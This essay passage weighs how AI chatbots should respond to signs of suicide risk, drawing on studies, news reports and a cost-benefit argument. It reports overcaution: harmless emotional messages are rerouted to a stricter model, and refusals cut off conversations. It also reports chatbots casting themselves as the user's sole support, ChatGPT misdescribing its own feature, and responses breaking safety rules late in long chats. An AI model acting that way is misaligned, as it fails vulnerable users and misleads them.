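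The effects of flagging a user depend a lot on what the chatbot does if the user declines help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, almost always in its first reply. After that, the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

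Neither repeating the advice to seek outside help after a user refuses it nor dropping it is obviously right. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the advice but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in all of its replies to refusals but rarely mentioned outside help again until the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, although the Dutch trial suggests that people often hold back because they misunderstand who deserves help.

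Nepal and colleagues measured what the chatbots wrote but did not measure how it affected people. They used a fixed script and left out the extra instructions and safety features of consumer apps. How persistent a chatbot should be remains unknown.

An assistant could also offer something to read. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes an Austrian trial with 266 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Reading an article by someone who had been through a similar experience slightly reduced their suicide risk for at least a week. The effect was larger among those who had recently made an attempt.

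### Switching models and refusing topics

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation was sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model. Some users called this patronising, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of people who were paying for a model of their choice. On OpenAI's forum, in *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a user complained that ChatGPT had suddenly started treating their story as inappropriate.

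When OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users left more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical, The Decoder reported. They said that grumbling about work or describing a fight in a fantasy game could trigger the switch. People who used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or cope with stress said the changes had made it harder to rely on, and one accused OpenAI of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent users.

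These complaints show that users may experience even a quiet intervention as a punishment. They come from unusually committed users, so they can't provide a false alarm rate, and they don't show that the stricter model gave worse answers to people in danger. Absolutist words would be a poor trigger for such an intervention, since people venting about work use plenty of them.

Refusing to discuss a topic is a stronger response. In a survey by Tang and colleagues, 32 users and 21 mental health professionals rated refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the short term, or slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the long term, or roughly neutral. The scenarios came mostly from online complaints, which probably lowered the scores.

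One interviewee was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, and compared it to losing a friend, but later decided ChatGPT had been right to recommend help. Another switched to Gemini. A refusal can end a conversation in which a worried user might have said more, and the company whose chatbot refused may never learn what happened to that user.

### Telling a relative or calling the police

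OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature limits the harm of a false alarm through human review and by warning the user before it notifies the contact. The user can also remove the contact at any time. OpenAI still warns that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through.

A mistaken notice could alarm a parent, start a quarrel or reveal something the user had wanted to keep private. A suitable contact may also become unsuitable within months. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to AI because of trouble with another person, often someone they would normally have relied on. One was having problems with a boyfriend who was their only support. Another had fought with their family and could not tell them or their friends that they were LGBTQ+.

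The feature is optional, so it can help only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a reporter, her editor and several other users had never heard about it from ChatGPT. When a colleague set up a new account and asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures.

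Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in the charity's support groups had wanted an option like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, thought that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be less willing to sign up, because many believe they are a burden.

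Emergency services can save someone who is about to act, when a banner might not. But they can also arrive uninvited, and in the United States the responders may be armed police. Tang and colleagues cite press reports of families who called for help with a mental health emergency and instead had a harmful encounter with the police. These reports show that the danger is real but not how often an unnecessary visit ends badly, so nobody can yet reliably estimate *F* for this action.

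OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but that it might refer cases where someone posed an imminent threat to others. A high absolutist index is such weak evidence of immediate danger that it could not justify a call to the police under any plausible weighting of false alarms against misses.

### People a gate on style would miss

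Nepal and colleagues' scripts offer a small test of what a style gate would miss. Clinicians helped write 15 opening messages, which range from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intention to die that day. Only two contain any of the 19 absolutist words. One of these, a passive wish to "never wake up", has an index of 9%. A message from a user who is at peace with the decision to die that day has an index of zero.

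A gate based on the index would therefore flag one of the five messages that express passive thoughts of suicide, none of the five that express active thoughts and one of the five that express intent. The messages are scripted, so the exact proportions mean little. Any current assistant would respond to all 15 because of their content, as the chatbots in the study did.

Indirect messages are harder to assess. Someone might ask how to close a bank account, what happens to a pet when its owner dies and how to word a letter to a sister, all calmly and on different days. Most people who ask these things are settling an estate or planning ahead. Asking why the person needs to know might reveal who is in danger, which counting words like "always" and "never" would not do.

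An assistant can detect the danger and still fail to get the person help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which played the role of a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on her laptop.

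ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. The recommendation suggests that detection was not the main problem, at least at that point. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess suicide risk, and that chatbots do not connect them with one. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to others. One case can't show whether Rottenberg would have told anyone without ChatGPT.

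Many AI companies face lawsuits from the families of people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. According to NPR, the families claim that the chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. The complaints present only one side, and they are mainly about what chatbots said to people in danger, not a failure to notice subtle signs in their language.

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. A more sensitive check at the start of the conversation would not prevent the later failure.

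### Costs that averages hide

Speakers of some dialects and languages would trigger more false alarms because their grammar produces more absolutist words. Suppose a dialect adds 0.3 points to every speaker's index. On the bell curves from the last section, a threshold of 1.80% would flag 27% of the dialect's speakers who are not at risk, compared with 16% of other users who are not at risk. It would also flag 61% of the dialect's speakers who are at risk, compared with 50% of other at-risk users.

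Whether that helps or harms the dialect's speakers depends on what happens to flagged users. If they get a useful offer of help, people who write more plainly lose out, but if the police visit them, the dialect's speakers bear more of the harm. Each visit may also be riskier for some of these speakers, since Tang and colleagues point out that marginalised communities may already face heightened surveillance and police violence. The cost rule would then require stronger evidence before acting on them, whereas a shared threshold would flag them more readily.

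If a developer set a separate threshold for each group, the assistant would have to guess users' dialect or ethnicity from their writing, which is intrusive and would produce more errors.

A second hidden harm is that people can start to conceal their distress. A therapist told Tang and colleagues that clients often stop confiding in her after she has to report their suicidal intent, because they fear she will call the police again. She can usually try to repair the relationship, but she doubted that an AI could. One user said that after a misjudged refusal, a chatbot no longer felt like a safe place and seemed to be watching.

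People could also learn to evade a gate based on style more easily than most detectors. Someone who notices that "I can't do this, nothing ever works" brings up a banner can write "I can't do this, it isn't working" without feeling any better. The gate would then miss the users who most want to avoid attention while still flagging those who have nothing to hide. If even one in 10,000 false alarms led someone to stop confiding in the assistant, the 197 million false alarms a week from the last section would cause almost 20,000 people a week to stop. Most of them would be in no danger at the time, but some might be later.

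People who get repeated false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. An ordinary user who sends ten 20-word messages a week would set off a per-message gate in about 45 weeks of the year. By the time that user needed the helpline number, they would have dismissed it dozens of times. Reviewers face the same problem, since almost every case they read would be a false alarm. A friend who has received three mistaken notifications may be slower to respond to a fourth.

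### The case for a sensitive gate

Defenders of a very sensitive gate can point out that a death is irreversible, while a person who sees a helpline number unnecessarily loses a second or two. Asking about suicide appears to be safe, and in the Dutch trial about a third of a reluctant group chose to go to the helpline when it was one click away. Defenders could argue that hundreds of false alarms for each correct flag are acceptable if the message saves even a few lives.

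A miss is much worse than a false alarm, but not every miss leads to a death. Suppose that a death is as bad as a million unnecessary helpline messages. For each American adult who dies by suicide in a year, more than 200 have serious suicidal thoughts, so suppose also that one in 200 users at risk would die without help, and that a message would prevent one in 100 of those deaths. A miss is then as bad as 1,000,000 / (200 × 100) = 50 false alarms, and the system should send a message when the probability that a user is at risk is above about 2%. For users flagged by the index, that probability is only 0.45%, so under these assumptions the flag alone would not justify a message.

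If a death were as bad as ten million unnecessary messages, the ratio would rise to 500, and the same flag would justify the message. People can reasonably disagree about the ten million figure. The share of deaths that a message prevents matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for AI assistants. An estimate based on link clicks would be too high, because some people who click would have sought help anyway and most would not have died.

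If showing a helpline number really has almost no downside, the assistant should make it available to everyone, for instance through a permanent link beside the message box. Wilcox similarly suggested that ChatGPT should ideally offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. Someone who writes calmly about finding a home for the dog would then see the same link as someone who writes "always" and "completely". But users could easily overlook it, so the assistant would still need to raise the subject when a user's meaning gives it reason to.
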